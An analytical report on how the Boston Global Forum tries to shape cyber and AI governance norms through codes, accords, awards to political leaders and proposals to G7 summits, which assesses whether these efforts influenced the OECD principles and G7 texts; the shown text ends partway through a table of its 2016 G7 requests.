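# How the Boston Global Forum tries to shape AI norms through political leaders

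## The organisation and its move from cyber conduct to AI ethics to "global enlightenment"

The Boston Global Forum (BGF) is a small policy forum in Boston that tries to shape how governments, companies and individuals use technology. Since late 2017 it has focused mainly on artificial intelligence. Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts and the 1988 Democratic candidate for US president, founded it in 2012 with Nguyen Anh Tuan, founder of the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet, and two Harvard professors, Thomas Patterson and John Quelch. It has no power to make rules. It writes codes, models and "accords", presents them at conferences, many of them at Harvard, and shows them to politicians. NYU DRI's *Boston Global Forum* (2025), a one-paragraph profile from the Development Research Institute at New York University, calls it "a policy forum and convening platform".

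Two of its founders still lead the Boston Global Forum. Dukakis is chairman, according to the forum's biography *Michael S. Dukakis* (2013, since updated), and Tuan is co-chair and chief executive as of spring 2026, according to the forum's *Nguyen Anh Tuan*. The other directors named in the forum's *Boston Finance Accord for AI Governance 24/7* (2025) are Patterson, Quelch, Nazli Choucri and Alex Pentland of MIT, and David Silbersweig of Harvard. Most of these people also wrote or signed texts discussed below.

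No tax filing under the BGF's own name has surfaced, but its sister body, the Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation (MDI), does file. Its 2024 return is available on Siviq, a website that republishes the returns of American nonprofits. The institute took in $232,616 that year, nearly all of it from donations, and spent $104,879. Its largest cost was conferences and meetings, at $39,882. It had no employees and three directors. Tuan worked about 20 hours a week for $26,000, while Dukakis and Patterson each worked two hours a week unpaid. Income has varied widely. Donations were $130,000 to $140,000 a year from 2020 to 2022, but total revenue in 2023 was one dollar. The institute reported no lobbying. The achievements it listed were meetings in Tokyo and events at Harvard to honour the science-policy official Alondra Nelson and President Emmanuel Macron of France. These figures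 suggest an operation run by a few people part-time, though they understate what the two bodies can spend if the BGF has separate income.

An organisation of that size cannot lobby many capitals at once, so its influence has to come by some other route. A theory of change is an account of how an organisation expects its activities, step by step, to produce the result it wants. What the BGF wants is mostly a change in norms, a norm being a shared expectation about how states, companies or people should behave, whether or not a law backs it. The BGF does not appear to have published a theory of change as such, but its practice implies one:

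1. A few academics and former politicians write a short text on how people should behave with some technology.
2. Well-known people sign it, help to write it or accept an award connected with it.
3. The BGF puts the text before political leaders, at its own conferences or around a summit.
4. Governments or international bodies take the content into official rules.

This is a reconstruction, though Tuan came close to stating it himself in an interview with a risk-management magazine. He said that a network including "partnerships with G7 nations", the United Nations and scientists such as Vint Cerf and Judea Pearl "ensures implementation-oriented solutions" (Weldon, *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance*, 2025). "Ensures" is a strong word, given that the BGF controls only the first two steps and part of the third, while the fourth is up to other people. The fourth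 step also depends most on wording, because an official can adopt a demand only if the text makes clear who has to do what.

### Rules for the internet

The BGF organises its work around an annual topic. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, an editorial board of media and public relations professionals helps to choose the topic, invite the speakers and manage publicity. Early topics were factory conditions in Bangladesh in 2013 and tension in the South China Sea in 2014. In June 2015, the Boston Global Forum (2015) announced that it would devote the rest of the year to cyber warfare, and that all its activities would go towards an Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC).

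The first version, *Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC) version 1.0* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015), came out that September. It addressed five groups: ordinary users ("net citizens"), policy makers, IT engineers, businesses, and educators and other influential people. Users were to be honest, show respect and not pass on anything unreliable. Engineers were to report any security gaps they found and not write viruses or launch denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock a site offline). Policy makers got the hardest rule, a ban on cyber spying at any level and against any target. Every major power has an intelligence service that does this, and the code gave no reason why a government would stop. It also proposed no complaints body, reporting or sanctions. The closest it came to a means of encouraging compliance was asking educators to "create honors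 and awards" for people who made cyberspace safer.

In the second version, *Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC) version 2.0*, which the BGF had planned for December 2015, Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues replaced much of the moral advice with practical instructions. The number of authors had grown from five to nine. The new code advised users to choose strong passwords and update their software, and engineers to follow the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the US standards agency. For policy makers, it listed sixteen norms from official sources instead of inventing its own rules. It credited twelve to the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body of state-appointed experts whose 2015 report set out voluntary norms for states in cyberspace, and four to the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. A G7 norm against stealing trade secrets and intellectual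 property for commercial gain replaced the earlier general ban on spying. This norm does not cover ordinary espionage.

An outsider could check compliance with some of the sixteen norms, such as the last, which is to join the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty. There was still no enforcement, though. The more precise norms also make it hard to credit the BGF with influence, because they came from official bodies. A government that kept all sixteen would have been doing what the UN experts and the G7 had already asked.

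The ECCC was not the first attempt at a code of conduct for cyberspace, although press coverage has described it as "first-ever". ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and conflict, published a paper on such a code in 2011. That September, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN General Assembly a draft international code of conduct for information security. The ECCC may have been unusual in 2015 for addressing teachers and software engineers in the same document as states.

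### Rules for AI

AI arrived two years later. Dukakis traces the AI World Society (AIWS), the BGF's AI initiative, to a meeting at his home in 2017. Its first large text was a report for the BGF's conference ahead of the 2018 G7 summit. In it Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues (2018), in *The AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy*, set out seven layers of rules and tasks, apparently after the seven-layer scheme with which network engineers describe data communication:

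1. Charter and principles: every AI system counts as an "AI Citizen", which must not endanger people's health, safety, dignity or freedom, or break the laws and social norms of the society where it operates.
2. Ethical frameworks: its behaviour must conform to the ethics codes of the UN and UNESCO, and it may serve only people and governments "that are themselves ethical".
3. Standards: a committee develops AIWS standards for data governance, accountability and the development of AI.
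4. Laws and legislation: AIWS advises political leaders on turning the first three layers into law.
5. International policies, conventions and norms: AIWS promotes its ethics, standards and legislative proposals for inclusion in treaties and other agreements.
6. Public services and policymaking: AI supplies political leaders with analysis, data and suggestions.
7. Business applications: AIWS works with companies on best practice.

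Layers 1 to 5 are the closest the BGF has come to writing down its chain of influence, in which principles lead to standards, standards to laws, and laws to treaties. In a preview just before the conference, the Michael Dukakis Institute (2018) devoted the sixth layer to transport, health care, education and the justice system. The published report devoted it to helping political leaders instead.

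The model is less clear than the ECCC about whom it addresses. The "citizens" in its first two layers are machines, but it assumes that humans remain accountable for what machines do, so the duties must fall on someone else. Layer 3 names governments, corporations, universities and "other relevant organizations" without dividing the work among them. The demands on states are clearer, with G7 leaders asked to sign an agreement that prohibits autonomous AI weapons and reserves AI for peaceful purposes. For enforcement, a planned committee would take part in audits, publish an index of AI threats and report on who respected ethics codes. The proposals also called for a UN treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention and anticipated an "AIWS International Court". All seven layers were to be complete by 20 February 2020.

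They called the model "aspirational and even idealistic", and the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Concepts of AIWS and AI Government* repeated the phrase that October. The description seems fair, since the model gives legislators a list of subjects for laws but no draft law.

*AIWS Report about AI Ethics* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) soon moved the focus from machines back to states, opening with the influence of large countries' governments and the lack of trust and consensus on values. AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age* (2020), which followed in September 2020, was the fullest attempt to assign duties. It borrows the eighteenth-century idea of an agreement among the members of a society to cooperate for mutual benefit, and divides the parties into five "power centers": individuals, governments, businesses, civil society and AI assistants. Individuals would control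 their own data and could visit any website, but could not hack or spread disinformation. Governments would pass laws to ensure that AI benefits society and provide a safety net. Businesses would accept common rules on AI and data ownership, with penalties for breaking them. The UN would draw up a convention on AI and create a specialised agency.

Unusually, the contract includes some detail on enforcement. A Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance would act as "the global authority to enforce" it, and companies would have incentives to trade only with firms and countries that upheld it. The threat of losing customers could work in principle. But ten people signed the text, among them Cerf, a co-designer of the internet's basic protocols, and two former national leaders. No government signed, and Google, MIT and Harvard appear only as the signatories' affiliations, so the parties with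 the heaviest duties had not agreed to them.

An earlier draft from May 2020, *Framework For Social Contract 2020* (Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues, 2020), named the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, India, Australia and Japan as the countries that should found the alliance. The list was gone by September, perhaps out of tact, since people dislike having their country signed up without being asked. Dropping it also removed a simple test of the proposal, which was whether those eight governments ever formed such a body.

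### An accord, an age and a bank

In January 2021, the BGF and the MDI went on to propose a worldwide agreement on AI in the Boston Global Forum's *Annoucement of the Artificial Intelligence International Accord Initiative* (2021). Dukakis described the goal more modestly, as "to stimulate a global conversation".

Choucri's draft, *Framework for AI Global Accord*, proposes an accord that would bring in citizens, governments, companies, civil society, AI innovators and analysts of ethics. She announces five basic principles but lists four: fairness, accountability, precaution towards new applications, and ethics in AI. Her precedents are the Convention on Cybercrime and the EU's data protection regulation, both of which bind the states that are party to them. The framework leaves open how binding the accord would be. It rests on consensus and respects national authority, and she writes that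 the precautionary principle "does not push for regulation". Yet its support system includes a "World Alliance for Digital Governance" as the global authority to enforce the accord. It is hard to see how this body could have the power to do that if states kept their authority.

The body that was eventually created has a similar name but a smaller role. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's opinion piece *Dukakis, Tuan, Pentland Say AI Bill of Rights Must Be Global*, the three men report that a meeting of the BGF and Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers, had established a Global Alliance for Digital Governance with a coordinating role. A later BGF statement quoted a supporter who recalled having called for an international AI regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency and observed that the creators of OpenAI now wanted one too. This shows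 agreement, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI got the idea from the BGF.

Choucri's framework first appeared as a chapter in *Remaking the World: Toward an Age of Global Enlightenment*, a 2021 book that Tuan edited and the BGF published with United Nations Academic Impact, a UN programme for universities. The forum turned the subtitle into a programme. Its *AIWS and the Age of Global Enlightenment* lists "anchors" that include open discourse, respect for diverse opinions and accuracy in communication. The forum holds that the new age requires all of them, and that they bind society, the economy and politics at every level. The anchors are therefore addressed to everyone, but the paper provides no means of enforcing them. Instead, it offers a demonstration in AIWS City, an all-digital virtual city that the Social Contract had already proposed.

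In 2025 the BGF widened its subject again, to include finance. A "Tokyo Accord" on AI and finance platforms came in March, followed by the Boston Finance Accord in April. The Boston accord's preamble calls finance the "backbone of continuous governance" and calls for governments and financial systems that use AI to serve citizens around the clock. It invokes the samurai code and four stories from an "AIWS Film Park", but names no regulator, deadline or penalty. Weldon reported that by August the BGF had also unveiled an AI-finance platform, a blockchain network, an ethical finance charter and an AIWS Bank. Weldon's account relies almost entirely on BGF officers and mentions no banking licence, capital or customers. In November the BGF launched an initiative on standards for digital assets.

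On 1 May 2026, Dukakis and Tuan were due to co-chair a Harvard conference for the 250th anniversary of American independence. The Boston Global Forum's *BGF Conference "America at 250"* (2026) presented it as a search for "a new model for America to lead the world in the AI Age". The two had written a book on the same theme to launch there. The BGF also held a roundtable that month on VNPT, Vietnam's state telecommunications group, and an "AIWS Trust Infrastructure".

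### One demand across ten years

Transparency is an example of how the wording changed along the way. Neither version of the ECCC uses the term. The nearest duty in the 2015 version was for engineers to report security gaps. The second version turned this into the UN experts' norm that states should encourage people to report vulnerabilities and share remedies. Both versions have the narrow, concrete aim of getting news of a flaw to the people who can fix it.

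The 7-Layer Model moved the demand to machines. It required an AI system to be "sufficiently transparent so as to expose its behavior" and to undergo regular audits. Dukakis and colleagues wanted the system's behavior, and elsewhere in the model its reasoning and decisions, to be visible so that people could rule out harm. They did not specify how much transparency was sufficient or who had to arrange the audits.

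An early text from the AI World Society proposed that governments legislate for transparency. The September 2020 version of the Social Contract required businesses to "enable independent audits for transparency, fairness, accountability, and cybersecurity". This made businesses responsible and gave independent auditors the job of checking them, but what businesses had to disclose was now vague. A company could claim to comply whether an auditor saw the training data, the model's reasoning or only a policy document.

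After that the wording became less specific. Choucri's accord has more oversight mechanisms than before, with monitoring systems, certification for AI assistants and a scientific committee to review innovations, but it does not state what anyone must disclose. The enlightenment programme includes a call for accuracy in "mass and personal communication", much like the 2015 instruction to net citizens. The only specific figure is the "100% transaction traceability" promised for the blockchain network in the finance projects. This is a design goal for a network that the BGF itself promotes, so it does not bind anyone else.

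The demand for disclosure was most specific between 2018 and 2020, but it was split between two documents, one covering what to disclose and the other who must disclose it. A regulator who wanted to use it would have had to combine them and add the missing measure.

### Adaptation or loss of aim

One can read this widening as sensible adaptation. The BGF changed its topic every year from the start, and its stated purpose in 2015 already included social justice and broader prosperity, so "global enlightenment" is a smaller change than it sounds. Much also carried over. The 2015 code and the 2020 contract both include citizens, governments and businesses, and the finance accord has a paragraph on cybersecurity. If the BGF had kept issuing advice about passwords, it would have had little to say once heads of government took up AI.

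The other reading is that the BGF lost an aim that anyone could check. The 2018 plan had a completion date and a court, and the first draft of the Social Contract named eight countries. A new technology explains why the content changed, but not why these checkable details disappeared. The Boston Finance Accord lists the work it builds on, from the founding of AIWS to the Social Contract, the Shinzo Abe Initiative of 2022 and the Tokyo Accord, but omits both the 7-Layer Model and the international accord. None of the later texts reports how far anyone had carried out the earlier ones.

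Adaptation fits the years up to 2020 reasonably well, because the change of subject brought more detailed duties. From 2021 the second reading fits better. The breadth may still have a purpose, since a theme as wide as enlightenment lets the BGF honour Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, for open government in one season and the Indian spiritual leader Sri Sri Ravi Shankar in the next, and invite bankers to both events. This helps with the second and third steps of the chain, where the BGF needs well-known people to attend and lend their names. The breadth is a handicap at the fourth step, because an official who wanted to act on the text would first have to decide what it required.

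## Former heads of state, scholars and awards

The BGF attaches well-known people to its texts in two ways. It keeps a network of former politicians and scholars who write and sign texts and speak at its events, and it gives two annual awards, mostly to people who still hold office. The network supplies content and credibility, while the awards briefly get a president's attention for a forum with hardly any staff.

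### The network

The Club de Madrid seems to be the BGF's main link to former presidents and prime ministers. Boston Global Forum's *The 2018 BGF-G7 Summit Conference* (2018) describes AIWS as a collaboration between the BGF, the MDI, the Club and "top AI thinkers". Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, president of Latvia from 1999 to 2007, became the Club's president in 2014. Her biography in AI World Society's *World Leaders For Peace and Security* lists her as a board member or patron of 30 international organisations, including the BGF, where she was on the Board of Thinkers. With so many other roles, she probably gave the BGF only a little of her time.

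Former leaders no longer make government decisions, so much of their value to the BGF depends on whom they can bring in. A ceremony for Ukraine that the BGF held with the Latvian Transatlantic Organization in April 2022 may be an example. Ukraine's ambassador began her speech there by greeting Latvia's serving president, Egils Levits. Vīķe-Freiberga may have helped to involve him, although the BGF does not credit her with doing so.

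Outside evidence shows that former leaders do take part. *JCU Institute of Future and Innovation Studies Joins High-Level Global AI Initiative*, a news item from John Cabot University, an American university in Rome, lists the speakers at a BGF symposium in December 2021. They included former prime ministers Shinzo Abe of Japan and Zlatko Lagumdžija of Bosnia and Herzegovina, and former president Ivo Josipović of Croatia. The university is not a fully independent source, because it had joined the initiative launched that day, but it had no obvious reason to list speakers falsely.

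The BGF also has strong links to Japan. Yasuhide Nakayama, a former state minister for defence, helped to announce "AIWS Government 24/7", a model for government with AI, in November 2024. In 2026 he was working with Tuan on "Japan Lumina", which Boston Global Forum's *Shinzo Abe’s FOIP Enters the AI and Data Age* presents as a way to bring the values of Japanese civilisation into the AI age. He also attended a two-day BGF event at Harvard in 2022. John Cabot University's *Institute Director Francesco Lapenta Invited to Harvard AIWS Award* lists Japan's defence minister at the time, Yasukazu Hamada, and a former adviser to Abe among the participants. Nakayama thus lends the BGF his reputation, helps with its texts, and perhaps provides introductions in Tokyo.

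Among the scholars, Nazli Choucri and Alex Pentland of MIT do much of the writing and also attend the meetings. Choucri helped to announce the forum's concepts of "AI-Government" in June 2018, and Pentland helped to announce the 24/7 model in 2024, according to a biography of the forum's chief executive from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank.

Vint Cerf, the internet pioneer, and Judea Pearl mainly contribute their reputations. Pearl won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and is known for his work on cause and effect. Cerf also signed the Social Contract and wrote for the BGF's 2021 book, and Pearl is a mentor of the AIWS Innovation Network, according to AI World Society's *World Leaders in AIWS*. The BGF has honoured both in return, and announced an archive house and statue of Cerf for the Vietnamese city of Nha Trang. It also uses their names freely. When Pearl posted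 on X about Iran's supreme leader, the BGF ran an item headed "Causal Inference + AIWS: A Practical Path to a New Iran".

### The World Leader for Peace and Security Award

According to the Boston Global Forum, its board of directors, "distinguished contributors, and thinkers" nominate and select the winners of both awards. The stated criterion is exemplary leadership, which leaves the selectors free to choose almost anyone. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which was part of the Dukakis Institute in 2020, has tighter rules for a comparable prize. It invites nominations from anyone in the world. CAIDP's *GLOBAL AI POLICY LEADERS* sets a deadline and four categories, and bars the center's own board and staff from winning. The BGF, by contrast, gave Vīķe-Freiberga the 2019 award while she was on its Board of Thinkers.

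The winners so far are:

| Year | Winner | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Shinzo Abe and Angela Merkel | Prime minister of Japan; chancellor of Germany |
| 2016 | Ban Ki-moon | UN Secretary-General |
| 2017 | Toomas Hendrik Ilves | Former president of Estonia |
| 2018 | Sauli Niinistö | President of Finland |
| 2019 | Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga | Former president of Latvia; president of the Club de Madrid |
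| 2020 | Ursula von der Leyen | President of the European Commission |
| 2021 | Andreas Norlén | Speaker of the Swedish parliament |
| 2022 | Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the Ukrainian people | President of Ukraine |
| 2023 | Mata Amritanandamayi (Amma) | Indian spiritual leader |
| 2024 | Emmanuel Macron | President of France |
| 2025 | Sri Sri Ravi Shankar | Indian spiritual leader |
| 2026 | The leaders of the United States and the American people | Jason Carter and Vint Cerf accepted |

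The BGF's pages give different winners for 2021. Boston Global Forum's *Celebrating 10 Years of the World Leader for Peace and Security Award* (2025) lists Niinistö for both 2018 and 2021 and omits Norlén. This is almost certainly a mistake, because John Cabot University named Norlén as the 2021 winner, as did the BGF in its 2024 list and in a November 2025 letter to all past winners. The award's name has also changed. Abe and Ilves won as World Leaders "in Cybersecurity", and the BGF later listed them under peace and security.

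Ten of the people in the table are politicians or international officials, and eight of them held office when they won. But two of the last four awards went to spiritual leaders, and the latest went to a country, with President Jimmy Carter's grandson and Cerf as "symbolic representatives". The Boston Global Forum (2026) still describes the prize as one for heads of state, heads of government and leaders of international organisations. The past winners it names in the same announcement are all politicians or international officials.

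Winners usually give a speech or send a message in return. Abe sent a message to an event in Tokyo, Niinistö recorded a video, and von der Leyen spoke by video link. Zelenskyy's ambassador accepted the award for him 65 days into Russia's full-scale invasion and asked for weapons. Macron sent a text for someone to read aloud, calling this "the best guarantee against deep fakes". Norlén gave a keynote, and Shankar came to Harvard in person.

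The award then brings the BGF an audience for whatever it is launching. In December 2020, von der Leyen's speech was on the same programme as a new report on AI and democratic values. Norlén's keynote a year later accompanied an action plan for a "Global Law and Accord on AI and Digital". Macron's message accompanied the release of a strategy report on AI and democracy. This is probably the award's main benefit to the BGF, since journalists and officials who would ignore a report from a small forum may notice one released alongside a message from the French president.

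The leaders, however, mostly talk about their own plans. Abe described Japan's new cybersecurity strategy. Macron defended France's record on regulating online platforms and invited everyone to the AI summit he was hosting in Paris the following February. In Boston Global Forum's *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2024* (2024), he came closest to the BGF's programme when he said, graciously but without committing himself to anything, that its quest for Enlightenment "can only resonate in France".

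Von der Leyen's speech is the most substantial of the set because it dealt with rules. She said that the Commission would present its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, the following week, and that the EU was proposing a Transatlantic AI Agreement. Dukakis, presenting the award, had already said that the BGF was "at one" with her on the need for an international accord. But the BGF's press release, in its *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2020* (2020), praised her for an EU-US agenda that she had already proposed. The BGF launched its own AI accord initiative a month later. It had called for a UN convention on AI that September, so it did not simply take the idea from her, but nothing in either speech suggests that she took it from the BGF.

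After the ceremony, the winner joins what the BGF calls the "BGF–AIWS Family". Abe spoke again in 2021, Norlén attended the Ukrainian ceremony in 2022, and von der Leyen contributed to the BGF's book. For other winners, the follow-up is more ceremonial. On the award's tenth anniversary, the BGF issued twelve digital cards with portraits of world leaders and announced a symposium, a concert and a dinner. According to Boston Global Forum's *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2025* (2025), Shankar is to lead a dialogue on interfaith values in government and AI. None of these activities obliges a winner to promote a particular rule.

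### The AI World Society award

The second award, World Leader in AIWS, began in 2018 and is closer to AI policy. Boston Global Forum's *World Leaders in AIWS Award* lists the winners as Ángel Gurría, secretary-general of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets economic standards (2018); Cerf (2019); Pearl (2020); Stavros Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador in Washington (2021); Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology (2022); Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's economic security minister (2023); Alondra Nelson (2024); and Audrey Tang (2025).

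The choice of Takaichi for an award when she was a minister looks shrewd in hindsight, because she has since become prime minister. A minister may also be easier to reach than a prime minister. The BGF now covers her career on its news pages, including her part in a G7 leaders' call in March 2026, but this coverage doesn't show that her government has used a BGF text.

Cerf was already friendly to the project when he received his award in 2019, and the award mainly tied his name more closely to it. He signed the Social Contract the next year. With Gill, the BGF was reaching beyond its existing supporters. He had helped draft UNESCO's guidelines on AI ethics and had run the secretariat of a UN panel on digital cooperation, so he knew how such documents are written. When he came to Harvard, the opening panel discussed the UN's Global Digital Compact, a planned agreement on digital technology,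 as a means of "fostering an Age of Global Enlightenment". John Cabot University's account says participants felt a sense of urgency, but it doesn't mention any BGF proposal that Gill agreed to take back to the UN.

### The argument from how norms spread

Political science offers a better case for this method than the BGF has made. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade states to adopt a new standard of behaviour, usually with an organisation as their platform. If they win over enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage begins, a "cascade" in which other states adopt the norm less out of conviction than to look legitimate and be well thought of. In the third, people take the norm for granted and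 stop arguing about it.

Finnemore and Sikkink thought that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of the world's states have adopted a norm, although some states count for more than others. Their example was the ban on landmines, which about 60 states supported by May 1997. More than 120 signed the treaty that December.

On this account, a small forum only needs to persuade a few governments that others watch, because the norm then cascades to others. Leaders also care about esteem, and a prize from a former presidential candidate, presented at Harvard, is an easy way to provide it. Nobody would expect an immediate effect, so a lack of results after a year or two would prove little.

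The BGF meets the early conditions because Dukakis and Tuan are norm entrepreneurs, have a platform, and have reached the leaders of Germany, Japan, France and the European Commission. But the range of countries is narrow. No head of state or government from China, Africa or Latin America has won the peace and security award, and a third of the world's states is more than 60 countries. The BGF may be trying to widen its reach, since Tuan met Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November 2026.

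The BGF does much worse on the later conditions. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that clear, specific norms are more likely to succeed than vague ones, and the BGF's texts have become vaguer since 2020. Finnemore and Sikkink were also describing governments that adopt a norm, which involves much more than accepting an award.

The BGF also uses esteem in a way that gives leaders little reason to adopt its proposals. In a cascade, states get approval for complying and risk disapproval if they don't. The BGF gives approval for things a leader has already done and asks for nothing afterwards. Macron would have lost nothing by ignoring every BGF proposal. A prize could put pressure on governments if the BGF published the rule it wanted and honoured only leaders who had adopted it, though this would probably leave it with fewer presidents to invite.

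In September 2026 the BGF announced the AIWS Trust Observatory, which is to keep a register of the AI safety promises that companies and governments make and compare those promises with their actions. This could, at least on paper, supply the missing disapproval. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS*, each warning will name who must act, and the first quarterly report is due at the end of January 2027. Criticising a past award winner would be a good early test of the observatory's independence.

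### The OECD's AI principles

Gurría's award is the best natural test of whether honouring the head of an organisation can get a text into its rules, because he led the OECD and the timing was favourable. He accepted the award at the Harvard Faculty Club on 25 April 2018, at the same conference where the BGF presented its 7-Layer Model. The next month, an OECD committee agreed to set up an expert group on AI principles. In May 2019 the OECD adopted those principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 leaders welcomed a version of them in June.

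The background to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the drafting without mentioning the BGF. It traces the work to a technology forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. Both took place before the award, and the forum took place before AIWS existed. More than 50 experts then met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee wrote a draft from their final document, approved it in March and sent it to the OECD Council, where ambassadors normally represent the member countries. A secretary-general can encourage such a process, but many other people worked on the text.

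The OECD has also published the names of the experts, and none is listed as representing the BGF, the MDI or AIWS. Two people from MIT and two from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, both a short walk from the BGF's usual venues, attended as technical and legal experts. An MIT research group also hosted one of the meetings, so distance does not explain why the BGF was not represented.

An expert could still have borrowed from the 7-Layer Model without saying so, and a drafting history would not show that, but the wording gives little support to the idea. Both texts call for transparency and accountability, as did many others at the time. The distinctive feature of the BGF's model was an "AI Citizen" with duties of its own, whereas the OECD addressed "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. Under the OECD's transparency principle, which is also more usable, those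 actors should give people enough information to understand a decision and to challenge it if it harms them. The award probably had no effect on the principles.

### Vietnam

One would expect the BGF to do best in Vietnam, because Tuan was prominent there long before he co-founded the forum. Before VietNamNet he founded VietNet, the country's first internet provider to use the standard protocols. The government named him one of ten outstanding young Vietnamese in 1996. In 2018 the national broadcaster, VTV, made him its person of the year for AIWS and his ideas on AI in government, so the BGF's work has had publicity there.

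The closest thing to adoption is an agreement to cooperate with the state telecommunications group VNPT. At the May 2026 roundtable at Harvard Business School, VNPT's chief executive, Huynh Quang Liem, presented plans for an AIWS Trust Dashboard, a trust rating, a trust index, a laboratory in Vietnam and training courses. Boston Global Forum's *Huynh Quang Liem’s Remarks at the BGF Roundtable on VNPT and AIWS* adds that these should start within VNPT and later expand across the country and region. This is more concrete than anything an award winner has offered. If VNPT rated its AI systems by a BGF standard, the standard would affect real products even though no law required it.

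So far these are only plans, as described by the BGF. The BGF also reports that Hanoi's highest-ranking leader, Tran Duc Thang, received a copy of Dukakis and Tuan's book on America at 250. The accounts of the gift and the VNPT partnership cite no Vietnamese law, decree or national strategy that credits the BGF, and it is unclear whether one exists. If one does, Tuan's earlier career would explain it at least as well as the awards or the involvement of former presidents.

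### The claim that the awards guide policy

In 2025 the Boston Global Forum wrote that Macron and von der Leyen show how the "culture of leadership" its awards promote "continues to guide policy and inspire action for global stability". It cited as evidence von der Leyen's private talks with President Trump at a G7 summit, the trade deal she negotiated with him, and Macron's announcement that 26 nations were prepared to give Ukraine military backing after the war.

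These things happened, but they are part of the normal work of a Commission president and a French president. The claim holds only if the award changed how they did that work, and the BGF does not say what it changed. Von der Leyen was already trying to rebuild transatlantic ties when the BGF honoured her for it in 2020, so her later work on those ties continued an existing policy. In a later article, the BGF claimed only that her actions in December 2025 "align perfectly" with the award's values, which could be true even if the award had no influence on her.

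An older release from the Michael Dukakis Institute, *Boston Global Forum Honors UN Secretary General’s Envoy on Technology Amandeep Gill*, credited the BGF with concepts that "are shaping groundbreaking international initiatives". But all five of its examples are the BGF's own projects: the Social Contract, the AI accord, the Global Alliance for Digital Governance, the AIWS ecosystem and AIWS City.

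The same leaders have received many other honours. Von der Leyen received the Atlantic Council's Distinguished Leadership Award in Washington as a "true European and transatlantic citizen", according to EU Reporter's *President von der Leyen stresses accomplishments of the strong EU-US partnership*. The BGF chose her for a similar reason. In New York she accepted the World Jurist Association's World Peace & Liberty Award on behalf of the whole Commission. Ilves won Germany's Reinhard Mohn Prize six months before the BGF honoured him. Vīķe-Freiberga received a Trailblazer Award in 2025 from the Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security (GIWPS, 2025). Any of these bodies could claim on the same evidence that its culture of leadership guides policy, but a leader with so many awards is unlikely to change course because of one of them.

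In October 2025 the BGF promised an "Ethical Impact Dossier", an annual and transparent report on the "measurable outcomes" of initiatives connected with the award. Three weeks later, in its letter to past winners, it described the concert and the dinner but didn't mention the dossier. The digital cards came out that same month. By early December 2026, no dossier had appeared. The Dukakis Institute's posts that autumn covered AI-written proofs, chip design and the Trust Observatory, but not what the awards had achieved.

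## Reports sent to G7 summits, and whether they changed anything

The effect of the BGF's reports to G7 summits is easier to test than the effect of its awards, because what the BGF asked for can be compared with the texts the leaders agreed to. The G7 has no permanent secretariat, and a different member hosts each year. The leaders' personal representatives, or "sherpas", negotiate most of the wording in the months before the leaders meet. An outside group that wants to change the text has to reach those officials, preferably early.

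The Boston Global Forum (2016) launched its BGF-G7 Summit Initiative on 26 January 2016, four months before the G7 summit in Ise-Shima, Japan. It planned twelve online talks on fighting cyberterrorism, each with one expert speaker and 100 respondents from around the world. A conference at Harvard on 9 May would then sum up the most promising ideas for the G7 leaders. The BGF intended to repeat this every year with the new host country.

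John Savage, a computer scientist at Brown University, did much of the work on the first report. According to *John Savage's Recommendations For Securing Cyberspace* (2016), a post from his department, Tuan asked him in February to prepare an agenda for the summit, and others at the BGF helped him turn it into a formal proposal. The BGF published some rough ideas on 7 March and a full set of proposals on 21 March. By 4 April, it was reporting that it had presented its recommendations to the summit's planners.

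The final paper was ready for the Harvard conference. Boston Global Forum's *BGF-G7 Summit Initiative Conference presents final proposals* (2016) reports that Dukakis handed it to Tsutomu Himeno, Japan's consul general in Boston, who forwarded it to the planners. According to Brown's post, the BGF also discussed the proposals with Japanese government representatives by video link that day. The paper therefore very probably reached officials in Tokyo, which is more than many think-tank reports achieve, but only 17 days before the summit. Himeno called the initiative very useful, but his praise carries somewhat less weight because the BGF listed him as a member of its own summit committee.

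### The six requests at Ise-Shima

Savage, Dukakis and colleagues made six requests in *Securing Cyberspace and the G7 Agenda* (2016). On 26–27 May 2016, the G7 leaders endorsed an annex to their declaration, the G7 Principles and Actions on Cyber, which covers many of the same topics.

| BGF request | Closest passage in the G7 annex | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encourage worldwide adoption of the G20's 2015 cyber norms, and the GGE norms with them, as the "Ise-Shima Norms" | Welcomes the 2015 GGE report, calls on all states to be guided by it, and repeats the G20 norm against commercial theft | Met, apart from the name |
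| 2. Endorse efforts to improve ethical behaviour online, such as the ECCC and a UCLA programme on global citizenship | None | Absent |
| 3. Bring technology vendors into discussions of norms for states | Cooperation with businesses on security, but not on writing norms | Partly met |
| 4. Set up national and international centres and mechanisms to reduce the risk of cyber conflict | Confidence-building measures between states and cooperation among incident response teams, but no new centres | Partly met |
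| 5. Encourage national cybersecurity experts to publish their best practices | Sharing of information about threats, but nothing on publishing defensive advice | Absent |
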